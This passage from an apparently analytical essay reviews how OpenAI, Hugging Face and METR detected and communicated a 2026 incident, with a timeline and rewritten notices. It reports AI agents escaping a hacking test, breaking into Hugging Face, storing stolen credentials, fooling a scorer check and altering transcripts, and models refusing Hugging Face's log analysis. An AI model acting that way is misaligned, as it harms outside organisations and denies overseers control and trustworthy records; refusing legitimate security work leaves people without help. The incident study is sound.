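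Disclosing Anthropic's interest might have made sceptics less suspicious, though some would have discounted anything the company wrote. A test by the AI Security Institute was worth more to them than a better paragraph from Anthropic.

### How the Hugging Face break-in unfolded

OpenAI's report was about harm that had already happened, so the main question is who knew about it and when. The timeline draws on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

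| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave each other messages in a shared software store and reach the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overload the store; responders find that agents have taken control of it, and rebuild it | OpenAI tells the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw, but the leaders handling the incident do not grasp that agents are cooperating |
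| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents soon reach the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI notices |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's main systems, and Hugging Face cuts them off | Hugging Face knows about the attack but not its source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Its users, the public and law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | Neither company knows that OpenAI's agents are responsible |
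| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | Both companies realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI discloses that agents also used accounts on other services | The public; OpenAI is contacting the services' owners |
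| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their findings | The public |

The two companies made the connection almost by accident. Drawing on a talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) explains in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because someone had used them in the attack.

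Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, citing Reuters, says OpenAI and Hugging Face first communicated on 20 July, but OpenAI says it enquired as a customer on 17 July. Reuters' sources may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's role. Either way, Hugging Face had gone to the FBI before OpenAI contacted the company about the attack.

Hugging Face also had delays. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but nobody connected them or raised their priority in time. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

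Hugging Face's first notice was still a good one. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had reached some internal data and credentials, that the company did not know which model was behind it, and that the company was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. But it included no request to AI developers, although Hugging Face's chief executive later said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory. A request such as "Please check whether your agents connected to our systems last weekend" might have prompted OpenAI to search its logs on 16 July, instead of asking only whether its data was safe.

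### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI's public notice of 21 July (2026) was accurate in outline, but the company or its investigators later had to correct or add to most of it.

| Subject | OpenAI on 21 July | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Its security team discovered the activity internally | The alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack |
| Others affected | None mentioned | Agents had used four accounts on four other services |
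| Main model | A "pre-release model" | An internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Motive | To obtain the test's solutions | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked |

The sentence about detection was the most misleading, because readers could think OpenAI had caught the attack in progress. Ten days later, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing on why it apparently had not. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, had been receiving information sooner, and Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reported a briefing by 23 July.

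METR's finding about motive was more surprising. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool a check on how they had obtained it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that OpenAI's version of the scorer contained no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. It also reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 (of 898) that no OpenAI model had solved.

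The evidence for this is good but not fully independent. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, far too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. The agents under investigation had also altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR checked. These limits could change the estimates of roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack. They are less likely to overturn the finding about motive, because the motive appears repeatedly in the agents' recorded reasoning.

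Hugging Face also revised its account. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that it "quietly" changed a post to make clear that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. Agents had got into a customer's application running on Modal. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changes like these are reporting failures only if the organisation makes them silently, and suggests marking each claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected.

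### The first report rewritten

Nobody has published the messages that OpenAI sent to Hugging Face on 20 July, so this section compares the rewrite with the public notice from 21 July. The rewrite is addressed to Hugging Face because Hugging Face could still act on what OpenAI had found.

> Reconstruction: first report from OpenAI, 20 July 2026
>
> To: Hugging Face's head of security, by telephone and then in writing
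>
> Decision: Will you cancel every credential on the attached list today?
>
> Mechanism: Our AI agents left a hacking test and probably entered your systems. They stored your credentials in an account on another service. Anyone who finds a working credential could log in. We have stopped the test.
>
> Assets: Every system those credentials open is at risk. You have already cancelled two of the credentials.
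>
> Time: We detected unusual activity yesterday and linked it to you today. Outsiders may have seen the files, so misuse could start at any moment.
>
> Likelihood: It is very likely (80–95%) that our agents caused the break-in you disclosed on 16 July. We cannot estimate the chance that anyone else has the credentials.
>
> Confidence: Our confidence is moderate. Your investigators found our server's name and the same outside account, but we have read only some of the agents' logs.
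>
> Response level: Respond now.
>
> Next update: 21 July, 6 p.m. UTC, even if we have found nothing.

The public notice contained no requests for Hugging Face or its users. Its main request was for security teams to apply for access to OpenAI's models, which reads a little like an advertisement. The rewrite puts the credentials first because they were the part of the danger that might remain. OpenAI had begun removing publicly accessible files from the agents' outside account, but a stranger could have copied them. The level is "Respond now" for the same reason, although the agents' own attack had ended a week earlier.

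The notice gave no date for the attack or its discovery. The rewrite gives the date of detection and a probability that OpenAI was responsible. In its August report, OpenAI says it judged on 20 July that the events were "likely" related. A stronger term seems justified, because the same credentials, server name and outside account appeared in both investigations.

The rewrite leaves out the agents' motive because Hugging Face did not need it to cancel a credential. The public notice said that all the evidence pointed to agents "hyperfocused" on solving the test, but METR later found something more complicated. If OpenAI had not made a claim about motive on 20 July, the claim would not have needed correction in August.

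OpenAI would have had to correct another part, because it knew of one outside account on 20 July and had found four by 28 July. With daily updates, the correction would have come in the eighth update.

> Reconstruction: update 8 from OpenAI, 28 July 2026, 6 p.m. UTC
>
> Our first report said incorrectly that the agents had used one account on another service. They used four accounts, on four services. In the attack on you, they used one to relay traffic and another to store data. They only read data from the other two. Please search your logs by 31 July for the relay and storage accounts, which are on the attached list. We are contacting the owners of all four services. The response level is now Plan, because you have cancelled the credentials. We still do not know exactly why the agents attacked you. We will send the next update on 29 July at 6 p.m. UTC.

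The correction comes first and repeats the old claim, so readers can see what changed without comparing two documents. The owners of the four services need their own warnings. Someone should have called the owner of the account that held the stolen credentials on 20 July, without waiting for OpenAI to find the other three.

Both messages would need attachments that Hugging Face could analyse. When its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with Anthropic's models, the models refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers instead. A sender with similar logs should ask whether the recipient has a tool that will process them.

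### Late detection and missing authority

Better wording on 20 July could not have protected Hugging Face from the attack, because nobody at OpenAI knew there was anything to report while Hugging Face's staff were fighting the agents. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. Only better monitoring, or a decision to keep the tests stopped after 5 July, would have changed that.

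An earlier warning inside OpenAI might have led to that decision. The alert of 27 June showed agents moving around an internal network. On its own, that is an incomplete path to serious harm, so the level is "Plan". But another team had seen agents reach the internet a month before. Together, the two observations complete the path and raise the level to "Respond now", because agents with orders to hack were cooperating and had already got out once. Someone could have written, "Agents in our hacking tests are working together and have reached the internet before. Do we stop the tests until we know how?"

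That is easier to see with the whole timeline. The on-call staff may not have known about the sighting in May. Even with a well-written message, they would have needed authority to halt an important test and some confidence that managers would support them.

OpenAI has since started to change this by writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and on who may pause a test or approve restarting it. In September it set deadlines for telling the public about misbehaving models. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that it will disclose simple cases within 6 business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, will take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Those deadlines are reasonable for a public account, but an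 organisation whose credentials are in an agent's files needs a telephone call the same day.
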